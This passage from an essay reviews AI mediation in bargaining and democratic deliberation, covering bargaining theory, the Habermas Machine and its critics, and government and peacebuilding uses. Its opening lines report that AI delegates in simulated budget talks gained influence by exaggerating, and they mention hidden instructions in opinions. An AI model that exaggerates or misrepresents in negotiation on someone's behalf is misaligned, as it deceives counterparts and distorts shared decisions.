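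A detector may spot an instruction hidden in an opinion, but "I strongly oppose this tax" looks the same whether or not the writer means it. In Anthis and colleagues' simulated budget discussions, AI delegates gained some influence by exaggerating. The direct test would be to pay some members of a Habermas Machine group for moving the group's statement toward their views. No such experiment appears to have been published.

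### Why some good deals fail

Satterthwaite later helped to prove a similar limit for bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller, one buyer and a single object that they cannot divide. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but sees the other's value as a random draw from a known range.
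- The two draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can refuse to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

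The theorem covers haggling, auctions and conversations with a mediator. For any way of bargaining, we can imagine a coordinator who hears both sides' values in confidence and then produces the outcome their own strategies would have led to. If neither side could gain by changing its strategy, neither can gain by lying to the coordinator. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means that any limit on what honest reporting can achieve also applies to every kind of bargaining.

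Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for £1,000. A sale creates a gain of *g* = *v* − *c*. For positive gaps, the probability density of *g* is 1 − *g*, so if every worthwhile sale took place the expected gain would be

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

or about £167.

To get every worthwhile sale, both sides must report honestly. The buyer has no reason to lie if they pay the seller's cost, because their report then affects only whether the sale happens. The seller likewise has no reason to lie if they receive the buyer's value. But someone then has to cover the difference, *v* − *c*, on every sale. This subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the sales are worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

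Without a subsidy, the best possible scheme allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The expected gain is then

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64

or about £141. The scheme loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gains, because the sales it loses are the least valuable ones.

A simple game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the buyer would pay up to *v* and the seller would accept as little as *c*, both in thousands of pounds. Neither can gain by changing strategy if the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer willing to pay £600 offers £483 and a seller willing to accept £500 asks for £583, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have gained them £100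 in total. A buyer willing to pay £900 and a seller willing to accept £300 would trade at £567.

| Procedure | Chance of a sale | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Every worthwhile sale, with a subsidy** | 50% | £167 |
| **Best scheme without a subsidy** | 28% | £141 |
| **Fixed price of £500, take it or leave it** | 25% | £125 |
| **Broker who maximizes profit** | 12.5% | £83 |

The gains in the first row do not subtract the subsidy, because it only moves money from an outsider to the traders. The fixed price needs no mediator, yet it achieves almost 90% of the gains of the best unsubsidized scheme. The broker does much worse because it allows a sale only when the gap is at least £500, and it keeps half of the gain. A company that runs an AI mediator and takes a cut of each deal could reduce the traders' gains in the same way.

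A more fluent mediator cannot raise the £141 limit if both sides bargain shrewdly and the theorem's conditions hold, because the coordinator in the proof already understands both sides perfectly and keeps their secrets. Changing the conditions can help, though. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the theorem assumes neither side can prove its value. Audited accounts or an independent survey could narrow the ranges of possible values, and if the ranges no longer overlap, a price between them always works.

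Repeated dealings can provide a weaker check, because a mediator that handles a hundred sales between the same two firms has reason to doubt a buyer that claims to be nearly broke every time. A subsidy would also work, if an outsider wanted the deal enough to pay for it. If each side owns half of the object, as business partners or heirs might, neither knows beforehand whether it will end up buying or selling, so the reasons to overstate and understate the object's value balance. In the uniform example, full efficiency is possible without a subsidy if the person who reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that value.

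Real negotiations often cover several issues at once. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) gives patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements as examples and describes private information as a serious obstacle to mutually beneficial deals.

### How people do against the limit

People sometimes beat the theoretical limit by being more honest than the theory assumes. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues found that buyers and sellers beat it when they could talk before naming prices, especially face to face. Pairs told each other what the item was worth to them or agreed on a single price.

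In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) gave sellers a cost of 10 or 70 and buyers a value of 30 or 90. With so few possible values, the theorem does not apply, and fully efficient bargaining was possible in theory. Talking face to face increased efficiency, but some traders still misstated their values and lost worthwhile deals.

People may be less honest with a text-based mediator than in a meeting. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues) found that when eBay's German site let people attach messages to their offers, negotiations broke down 14% less often among those who used messages because of the change. But *Behind the Screens* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2023) found that moving a bargaining experiment from face-to-face to digital communication reduced efficient decisions by 22.5 percentage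 points. Bargaining by text seems to work better than exchanging offers alone, though not as well as meeting in person. It is unclear whether people would find it easier to lie to an AI than to another person.

Real negotiations can also fall well short of the theoretical limit on efficiency. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen analysed about 265,000 negotiations over used cars and estimated that 17 to 24% of pairs failed to trade even though both could have gained. The limit in this market was close to full efficiency, so much of the loss must have had other causes. A mediator could reduce that loss without contradicting the theorem.

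### Intermediaries that keep both sides' secrets

Inventors face a different problem, because an investor who has seen an idea may use it without paying. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) give the example of John Harrison, whose marine chronometer let sailors find their longitude at sea. By their account, he spent forty years trying to get the reward after showing his work. They propose that AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to stop even its owner from seeing what happens inside.

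1. The investor gives an agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives another agent the secret.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, which assesses it and offers a price.
3. If both agents accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the program deletes everything.

In their model, the two agents each get half of the gain from working together. If an invention is worth £100,000 with investment and £40,000 without it, the gain is £60,000, so the inventor receives £70,000 and the investor keeps £30,000. Without the secure hardware, the inventor would reveal nothing and make £40,000 alone.

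This works because the investor's agent can inspect the invention. Nobody can inspect what an ordinary buyer would be willing to pay. Secrecy makes it safer for the buyer to tell an agent the truth, but the buyer may still profit from giving the agent a misleadingly low budget.

The hardware can also fail. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between several providers, so that they would have to collude to steal it. Suppose three providers would have to collude, each has a 50% chance of detection, and detection costs each of them £1 million. The chance that nobody is caught is one in eight. By the paper's formula, colluding pays only if the secret is worth more than £21 million. This assumes that someone can collect the penalty.

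AI agents also have to judge whether the environment is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about inventions. Another model scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model was told about security | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| **No secure hardware** | 0.30 |
| **Secure hardware, with no proof** | 0.45 |
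| **Secure hardware, and a check that passed** | 0.47 |
| **Secure hardware, and a check that failed** | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim of safety raised disclosure by almost half, and proof added little on average. Models differed widely, however. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more and GPT-4o much less. All ten models became more guarded after a failed check. The experiment used no real secure hardware, and newer models may respond differently, but an inventor would still want to test an agent before trusting it with a secret.

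Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose a more general intermediary in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. Two people who want to know which of them is richer could agree on a model, a prompt and the only permitted answers, "first" and "second". The model would receive both figures but could reveal only who had more. Cryptography can already do this task, but it is impractical for messy problems such as comparing two companies' plans.

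People using such an intermediary would have to trust that the model interprets the task correctly, favours neither side and retains none of their data, and that only the agreed answer is revealed. They would also need to check that the operator is running the agreed model and prompt. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that current technology only partly meets these requirements, and that the guarantees are weaker than cryptographic proofs. Checking is easiest when the model's details are public, but attackers can then study it for weaknesses.

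### AI that works for one side

Most people are more likely to bring their own AI to a negotiation than to share one. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three trading games in groups of three. They traded coloured chips whose values differed between players, and nobody knew the others' values. In one game an AI recommended moves, in another it commented on the player's own ideas, and in the third it could act for the player. Players chose each turn whether to use the AI.

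More participants preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but groups' total gains rose significantly only when delegates were available. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in all three games, but people often changed or ignored its advice. One side's use of AI does not have to make the other side worse off. Players who did not use a delegate gained 21.6% more when others did, because they received better offers.

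The game allowed only offers, so nobody could bluff in words. An agent that finds good trades may also concede too easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models bargained conservatively and accepted most offers, which a tougher opponent could exploit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms could use agents to bargain with many suppliers they would never negotiate with individually. Small mistakes repeated across those deals could become expensive. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents working for invented users, found that reaching agreement does not show that an agent represented its user faithfully.

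Using an AI delegate may also make other people less generous. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which any two or three members of a group could agree to divide 12 points. Humans made every decision, but some were presented to the others as AI. In mixed groups, the players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round. Most of the gap came from getting worse terms rather than being left out of deals, and it remained even when all three players agreed to the deal.

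The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, though there could still be a modest difference. People who use delegates may therefore have a reason to hide that they do, which would give the other side one more thing to suspect.

Coaching leaves the person in charge, but there is little evidence that it leads to better deals. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared a specialised AI coach, ChatGPT and a handbook among 267 people. The specialised coach reduced fear more than ChatGPT did, according to a follow-up paper, *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026). But the handbook left people feeling more capable than either AI did, and they found it easier to use. Participants liked rehearsing with the AI but wanted an overview of the whole negotiation first, whereas the coach gave advice in pieces.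 These results are participants' own ratings and don't show whether they later negotiated better terms.

AI advice can also make agreement harder. Lawyers cited in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026) say that using AI has given clients unrealistic expectations, introduced wrong or irrelevant case law and made clients second-guess their lawyers more often.

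A chatbot that makes a client overconfident could prevent a settlement. Suppose a claim is worth £100,000 if it succeeds and a trial would cost each side £10,000. If both sides think the claimant has a 50% chance, the claimant should accept anything above £40,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to £60,000. If a chatbot persuades the claimant that the chance is 75%, the claimant will want at least £65,000, which is more than the defendant should pay, and they will not settle. Better advice could make a settlement possible when a client starts out overconfident.

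The lawyers' complaints are plausible, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Lawyers see the cases where a client argues with them, and they benefit when clients rely on their advice. Comparing settlement rates among similar clients with and without AI would be more informative.

### Making a deal stick

An agreement that everyone likes may still fail if someone can later gain by breaking it. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) models a mediator that commits to a rule in advance, hears private reports and then recommends what each person should do. The mediator cannot enforce its recommendations, so its plan works only if people want both to report truthfully and to follow the advice.

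Most AI mediators cannot enforce an agreement. The Habermas Machine, Polis and Habermolt produce statements or maps of opinion that bind nobody. Hale and Gratch's mediator helped people settle a role-played dispute, in which no seller had to send a real refund. The proposal from Stephenson and colleagues is an exception because the program itself exchanges the invention for the payment.

Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as ways to make commitments. A contract is often the simplest of these to add, since people can usually turn a mediated agreement into one by writing down and signing the terms. An AI could help by making the terms specific, because a court can enforce a payment of £500 by 1 March but can do little with a promise to "be more considerate". Contracts are less useful for small disputes, because few people will spend £200 on a court case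 to recover £60.

Escrow works for smaller sums. Suppose a buyer agrees to return a jersey for a refund, but each side wants the other to go first. A third party can hold the £60 until a courier confirms delivery. A deposit can also make cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a player who defects loses more than the half point gained by defecting. Escrow requires someone to be able to check whether a promise was kept, so it is better suited to refunds than to apologies.

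Reputation can work without a third party holding money. A seller who keeps the £60 but loses £3 on each of the next 30 sales because of a bad review ends up £30 worse off. A bad review is a much weaker threat to a seller who is about to close the shop. Reputation also depends on honest reviews, and a buyer can threaten to post a false one to get a refund they are not owed. Even with the money in escrow, someone may have to decide whether the returned jersey is the one the seller sent.

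## Objections to making agreement the goal

Some critics object to AI mediators because they doubt that agreement is the right goal, even when the agreements are fair and people keep them. Tessler and colleagues call agreement "a prerequisite for people to act collectively", but people can act collectively while disagreeing about a decision if they agree on how to make it. A parliament, for example, can pass a law that 49% of its members oppose, as long as the losers accept the vote.

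### Fishkin's trilemma

The developers' case for AI mediation starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that it is hard for democracies to meet three goals at once. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes these goals as counting everyone's voice equally, having as many people as possible take part, and having citizens think issues through.

| | Equality | Mass participation | Deliberation |
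|---|---|---|---|
| **National vote** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Online forum** | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| **Deliberative poll** | Yes | No | Yes |

The paper's opening example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates criticised the old rules in public consultations, which led to a new formula that doctors and patient groups both praised. But the process took 20 years. The developers hope AI could make such consultations much faster and open them to far more people, while a voting rule keeps everyone's influence equal.

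One proposal for large groups is to work in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one text against a thousand opinions.

However, layers can make influence less equal. Suppose 1,000 people are divided into ten clusters of ten tables, with ten people at each table, and each level follows its majority. A proposal with six supporters at each of six tables, in each of six clusters, would win with 216 supporters. A mediator that blends views would make this less likely, but the developers acknowledge that the layered method still needs testing.

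### Habermas and the machine named after him

In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas distinguishes two ways people coordinate. In strategic action, someone tries to get a result from others, using threats, rewards or whatever words will work. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding by making claims that others are free to question. Someone who says "we should close this street because the traffic is making children ill" is claiming that the traffic does make children ill, that this justifies closing the street, and that they mean what they say. If a listener challenges any of these claims, the speaker owes them a reason.

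Habermas thinks people who argue over a disputed claim have to assume that they could in principle reach an agreement based on reasons. The blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024) quotes his explanation of "in principle": "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough".

This describes what people assume when they argue sincerely, not how their arguments will end. Tessler and colleagues credited Habermas with predicting agreement under ideal conditions, but the blog post says the book they cite contains no such statement. It adds that Habermas expected many political conflicts to end in a compromise or a majority vote. He also thought that political decisions belonged in parliaments and similar institutions, while the wider public went on disagreeing.

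Habermas, who died in March 2026 (Verovsek, 2026), complained that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for promotion, according to a report in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* summarised in *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service.

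Alessandro Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, which is roughly people's freedom to work out together what they think.

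A new name would not answer this objection, because the machine selects the draft that people will probably endorse. Suppose two drafts defend a later retirement age, one with a sound argument about pension costs and the other with a false but more appealing argument. The machine would tend to select the second. In Habermas's terms, choosing words for their effect is closer to strategic action than to communicative action. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, within his framework, chatbots are not communicative agents, although they affect the communicative agency of the people who use them.

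But the objection applies to only part of the procedure. Participants give reasons in their opinions, read other people's reasons in the group statement and can challenge that statement in their critiques. They cannot question someone who disagrees with them and hear the answer, so Sætra, in his post for Communications of the ACM, denies that the process is deliberation. Whether a process without direct conversation counts as deliberation is partly a matter of definition, but an experiment could show whether people endorse bad arguments as readily as good ones.

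The developers reply that a group statement need not express a single view. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement as the fair outcome of a discussion without agreeing with everything in it, a form of "settled disagreement". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that changing the machine's instructions could make it highlight areas of disagreement.

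This reply has support in political theory. According to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek responded to criticism of consensus as an ideal by proposing *meta-consensus*, which can be agreement on which values matter, which beliefs are credible or which options to consider. Neighbours divided over closing a street might agree that children's health and shopkeepers' incomes both matter, that the traffic figures are credible, and that the choice is between closing it permanently, at weekends or not at all. They could still vote in opposite ways. The developers also use the term when people accept an outcome because the process was fair.

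The reply is more convincing about what such a system could do than about the system the team tested. The team trained that system to maximize endorsement, so a statement recording a disagreement would win only if people preferred it to a compromise. Participants could rate a statement poorly but could not vote against having one at all. Adding a "no joint statement" option to the ballot would be an easy way to find out how often groups want a joint statement.

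### Whose idea of democracy?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine's design contains a narrow and contested idea of democracy. The argument starts with the questions, which a language model generated from examples that the researchers had written, including whether horoscopes are good for people to read and whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations. The word "further" can imply that taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández contrasts this way of choosing questions with the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that the members of a democratic association should control its agenda.

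He concedes that writing the questions is not strictly part of the machine. A council could let residents choose them, so this criticism applies mainly to the experiments.

He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, but he bases this on the 2022 system, which added up predicted agreement. The 2024 system counts rankings instead. A broader version of the criticism applies to both systems, because they take people's preferences as given and search for the text that best satisfies them. Palomo Hernández thinks deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. Some participants did change their views, but he attributes this to the machine's proposals rather than to arguments between equals.

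In reply, the developers describe the aggregation rule as a "transparent lever". Anyone can read the rule, see how it treats minorities and propose a different one. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a consensus and hoping it weighs everyone's views fairly. In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh call for one such change.

However, the rule controls only the last step. The drafts and predicted rankings come from language models, which are much harder to inspect. In the experiments, the researchers chose the rule without giving participants a say. Palomo Hernández argues that in a democracy even the procedure should be open to challenge.

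Zaghouani proposes a design that would give participants more control. Each draft would receive a score:

Score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main groups of opinion, and diversity measures how well it reflects minority groups. Erasure rises when the draft leaves out important criticisms. Suppose two drafts have these scores.

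| | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smooth compromise** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Statement that names a disagreement** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If only endorsement counts, the compromise scores higher than the other statement. If α is 0.4 and the other weights are 0.2, the compromise scores 0.34 and the other statement scores 0.52. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the weights beforehand. Every draft would include a line about unresolved conflicts, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them.

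Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for testing. Tests could measure how endorsement changes when the system gives more weight to minority views, or whether people use their right to challenge a clause. They could not determine which weights are right, because that depends on how much agreement a group should give up to keep a disagreement visible.

### Conflict, parties and companies

In a second paper from 2025, Palomo Hernández and Oleart make a more political objection. In Zaghouani's summary, they argue that treating democracy's problems as technical takes the politics out of them and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens with government, such as parties and trade unions.

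In a dispute over rents, a tenants' association can gather evidence, organise a protest or back a candidate, none of which a tenant can easily do alone. The Habermas Machine would take a paragraph from each tenant and landlord and search for wording that both sides would endorse. Each person would have an equal vote on the text, but the landlords would still have the bargaining power that comes from owning the homes.

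The objection also concerns who runs the system. If citizens reach agreements through Google's software, Google has some influence over how they understand each other. In his own article, Palomo Hernández goes further, suggesting that publishing research on the machine works as marketing, because people who see AI as less risky will demand less regulation. He gives no direct evidence for this effect, but researchers could test it fairly easily by describing the machine to a random half of a survey sample and then asking everyone about regulation.

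The developers' best reply is that the tool belongs inside a larger process. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* treats the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject. It also suggests that a party could use such a tool to write its platform, or several parties could use it to negotiate the wording of a law. In both cases the parties would use the mediator without giving up their role.

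The developers leave open who should train and run a mediator. A public body could run one on a model with downloadable weights. This would reduce a company's day-to-day control, but the company that trained the model would still have shaped how it writes.

A deeper disagreement is whether politics should aim to end conflict. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that democracy manages conflicts between values without finally resolving them, so that people who lose today can try again tomorrow. An AI system, by contrast, has to optimize for something, such as consensus. Two people could accept every result in the 2024 paper and still disagree about whether a less divided group is a good outcome. Someone who sees politics mainly as a way to solve shared problems will welcome it, while someone who sees it as a contest between opposing interests may worry that the weaker side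 has given up too soon.

Trying to agree at one meeting does not stop anyone from campaigning against the result the next day. The risk of discouraging opposition is greater if a minister presents the group's statement as proof that the public has made up its mind. Researchers could check how often officials do this, and whether people who use AI mediation tools become less active in parties, unions or campaigns.

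### Skills and relationships

One objection is that people lose something when a machine works out their agreement for them. Evidence could do more to settle this objection than the others. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026), DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, compares the skills of deliberation to muscles that weaken without exercise. It lists seven skills: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

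DemocracyNext judges tools by a test borrowed from the scientist David Krakauer, which is whether people keep the skill when the tool is taken away. People who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, so the abacus strengthens their skill. Other tools do the work for people and leave them less able to do it alone. DemocracyNext puts the Habermas Machine in this second group because participants never have to face or feel accountable to each other.

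The loss could also make agreements less durable. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that the civic learning people gain from deliberation helps create the conditions for binding agreements. This is plausible, since neighbours who have spent an evening arguing about a shared garden may be more reluctant to let each other down. The developers concede that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy, and they regard it as an open question whether scalable AI mediation needs these relationships to produce good, lasting proposals.

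Part of the evidence for this objection comes from studies, cited by DemocracyNext, of what people gain from ordinary assemblies. Participants became more tolerant of other people's political views, trusted fellow citizens more, felt more able to influence politics, and talked about politics more with family and colleagues. The studies suggest what people might miss by using a machine instead, but they do not compare the two.

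More direct evidence comes from an experiment on other kinds of work, which DemocracyNext cites. People who had used AI for only ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse when they lost access to it. Doing worse just after losing a tool does not show a permanent loss of skill, and the result may not apply to reaching agreement with neighbours. DemocracyNext acknowledges that researchers have not tested many of these technologies in this way, so its classification of them rests mostly on reasoning.

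Some facilitators told DemocracyNext that the energy went out of the room when AI took over making sense of a discussion. One described grouping ideas into themes as "the heart of the process". Facilitators have a professional interest in this work, but they are well placed to see what happens when participants stop doing it.

*Agora* (2026) provides some evidence against these objections. It describes a tool that uses AI to organise real people's views and help students practise finding consensus. In a randomized experiment with 44 students, those with the full version reported better perspective-taking, and their consensus statements acknowledged other views better. The experiment was small, and one of its main measures was self-reported. It suggests that AI can help teach people to find consensus when the tool is designed for practice, but it is weak evidence about AI that writes the statement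 for them.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* also cites a study of group discussions on Stanford's deliberative polling platform. Participants rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as discussions with a human moderator, including on whether they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. They talked to each other by video while the AI managed the conversation, so AI can assist a discussion without keeping people apart.

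The developers can also reply that AI mediation could include people who would otherwise be left out. Members of a 100-person assembly may learn a great deal, but the rest of the city learns much less. If an AI mediator let thousands more take part, each might learn less than an assembly member but more than they would have by staying at home.

Researchers could test for skill loss by randomly assigning groups to use the Habermas Machine, hold a discussion led by a human facilitator, or do neither. A few weeks later, every group would discuss a new issue without AI, and outside judges would rate how well people listened, gave reasons and reached decisions. If the machine's users did worse than the groups that had done neither, the machine would have damaged their skills. If they did worse only than the groups with a facilitator, they would have missed a chance to practise, which matters much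 less if they would otherwise have had no discussion.

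## Use by governments, peacebuilders and dispute services

The most common documented use of AI in public consultation and other citizen participation is sorting what citizens say. Helping citizens agree is much rarer. The broadest survey is by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 cases from 22 countries and divides them into nine kinds of use. A policy brief on the same research, published with the same title by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), gives the number of cases of each kind.

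| Use | What the AI does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Sense-making** | Sorts, groups and summarizes what people write | 15 |
| **Virtual assistance** | Answers questions about an issue or how to take part | 9 |
| **Translation** | Lets people take part in their own language | 8 |
| **Facilitation** | Helps run live discussions and points out common ground | 2–4 |
| **Moderation** | Filters out spam and abuse | 2–4 |
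| **Transcription** | Turns speech into text and text into speech | 2–4 |
| **Simulation** | Shows what a policy or building plan might lead to | 2–4 |
| **Information development** | Drafts material and adapts it for different readers | 2–4 |
| **Participation architecture** | Provides a platform built for constructive discussion, such as Polis | 2–4 |

The report has no separate category for mediation. The closest is facilitation, but its examples mostly involve managing or recording a conversation. In Chile in 2021, 514 people spent three days discussing pensions and healthcare online, while an AI called Alice divided up speaking time and encouraged everyone to join in. The report's only example of an AI that writes consensus statements is the Habermas Machine, which comes from a research experiment.

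The counts are only a rough guide, because the researchers found the cases through desk research and many tools do several jobs at once. The report's main chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, warns against generalising from the cases. Still, a tool that sorts comments has an obvious appeal for a government department. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses can occupy 25 analysts for three months.

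The government's own tool for this work, Consult, found themes well in responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, but had trouble detecting themes it had missed. The OECD chapter cites an estimate that using Consult everywhere would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That is about £267 per hour, so the estimate presumably includes more than analysts' pay.

### Joint demands from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

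From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used these tools to look for common ground. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. Their team, which included Bakker, worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders.

Because trust was low, Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. Each dialogue had the same steps.

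1. Participants answered questions anonymously on Remesh, an online platform, and voted on some of each other's answers.
2. Software predicted the votes they had not cast and picked out answers likely to have support on every side.
3. A GPT-4 model listed the separate ideas in those answers and wrote a clear version of each, keeping participants' own phrases. Human experts reviewed the results.
4. Participants voted on the finished statements and then discussed them.

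The second step used two methods. The simpler one applied the Rawlsian rule to groups instead of individuals, so an answer's score was its level of agreement in the group that liked it least. As in Polis, groups counted equally regardless of size, which mattered because the team expected unequal numbers from each side.

This method can reject a good answer because of one wrong prediction about one small group, such as young religious men. The team therefore also used the formula behind Community Notes, which does not need anyone to define the groups. It predicts person *p*'s vote on statement *s*, where 1 means agree and −1 means disagree, as

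vote ≈ μ + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ × *f*ₛ

Here μ is how readily people agree in general, *i*ₚ is how readily this person agrees, and *i*ₛ is the statement's appeal to people on any side. The last term captures the main division among the voters. It is positive when the person and the statement lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

If μ and *i*ₚ are 0 and two people have leans of 1 and −1, a statement with an appeal of 0.3 and a lean of 0.6 gets predicted votes of 0.9 and −0.3. One with an appeal of 0.6 and a lean of 0.1 gets 0.7 and 0.5. The team kept statements close to an ideal point with a lean of 0 and an appeal of 2. The second statement is 1.40 from that point and the first is 1.80, so the second is more likely to be kept. An answer went forward if it passed either test.

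The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region. At least 84% of participants on each side supported each statement. Participants voted on the finished text, so the result tested the software's predictions in a way that a simulated vote cannot.

The participants already worked for peace, and the process was designed to find whatever they shared. The result shows that they had demands in common, but it doesn't show that the two publics would accept them. A joint demand on a third party may also be easier to agree on than a deal that requires concessions from each side. Konya and colleagues call their paper a case study, not research, and had little chance to run controlled comparisons, so it is hard to say how much the language model added. It is also unclear whether any government acted on the demands.

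The United Nations has used Remesh more widely, running more than 60 such dialogues since 2020 by Konya and colleagues' count, in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and Bolivia. In Libya, it held five live polls between October 2020 and January 2021 to learn what the public thought about the civil war and the country's future. Stephanie Williams, who led the UN's work there, used such dialogues during ceasefire negotiations. The software helped a human mediator learn what ordinary Libyans thought, which is valuable when armed groups claim to speak for them, but it was not used to carry proposals between the two sides.

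### A residents' panel on social care

Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) is an unusually frank account of a London borough's use of similar tools. From September 2025 to March 2026, the council asked residents about adult social care, the support needed because of age, illness or disability. The project was the first trial of Waves, a method that alternates between large online consultations and a small representative panel. The think tank Demos led the programme with money from Google's charitable arm. Camden's delivery budget was £31,500, not counting staff.

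In the first phase, more than 1,200 residents used Remesh, the platform the peacebuilders had used, to write about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. They also voted on each other's answers. Camden discarded the platform's predicted votes and consensus analysis because the provider had not resolved some technical questions. The peacebuilders' statements had been selected using the same kind of prediction.

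A panel of 41 residents then heard from experts and suggested 71 actions. The panel used PSi to rank them, an audio platform that was supposed to run small discussions with fewer human facilitators. Staff still had to help, and participants found PSi harder to use than Zoom. Because there were so many ideas, each discussion lasted only ten minutes and some people didn't get to discuss every idea. The council concluded that the exercise "lacked sufficient rigor".

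After more than 550 residents had commented on the emerging results, 30 panel members returned for 12 hours of discussion on Zoom, led by human facilitators. The members listed what they expected from individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. The panel had decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and each of the five sets of expectations got between 83% and 97%. In a survey afterwards, 93% of panel members said the outcome fairly reflected the discussion.

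The strongest agreement therefore came from the part of the process that relied least on AI. This shows that a council can get a high level of consensus with an ordinary video call and good facilitators, at least among the people who stay (11 of the 41 did not return). It doesn't show that AI would have done worse at that stage, because the panel had already spent months learning about the subject.

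Officials reported the results to the council's cabinet in July 2026 in *We Care* (Camden Council, 2026). They asked the cabinet to note the expectations and support a campaign to publicise them, and said they were not seeking a formal decision. They proposed to use the findings in the next social care strategy, due for approval during 2027, and to improve the council's advice on care. They also planned to send the findings to a national commission on social care and to bring the panel back in the autumn to explain what had happened. Any new services would need a separate business case.

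It will be hard to tell how much the residents influenced Camden Council's strategy, because the council says it was already taking most of the actions they suggested and that their priorities closely matched its own. A strategy that gives people more choice over their care would satisfy the panel, but the council might have written it anyway. The few ideas that were new to the council would be a better test, since officials could record which ones they adopted and why they rejected the rest.

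The paper mentions one participant who acted on the discussions, by contacting the national association of social care directors to campaign for free public transport in London for care workers.

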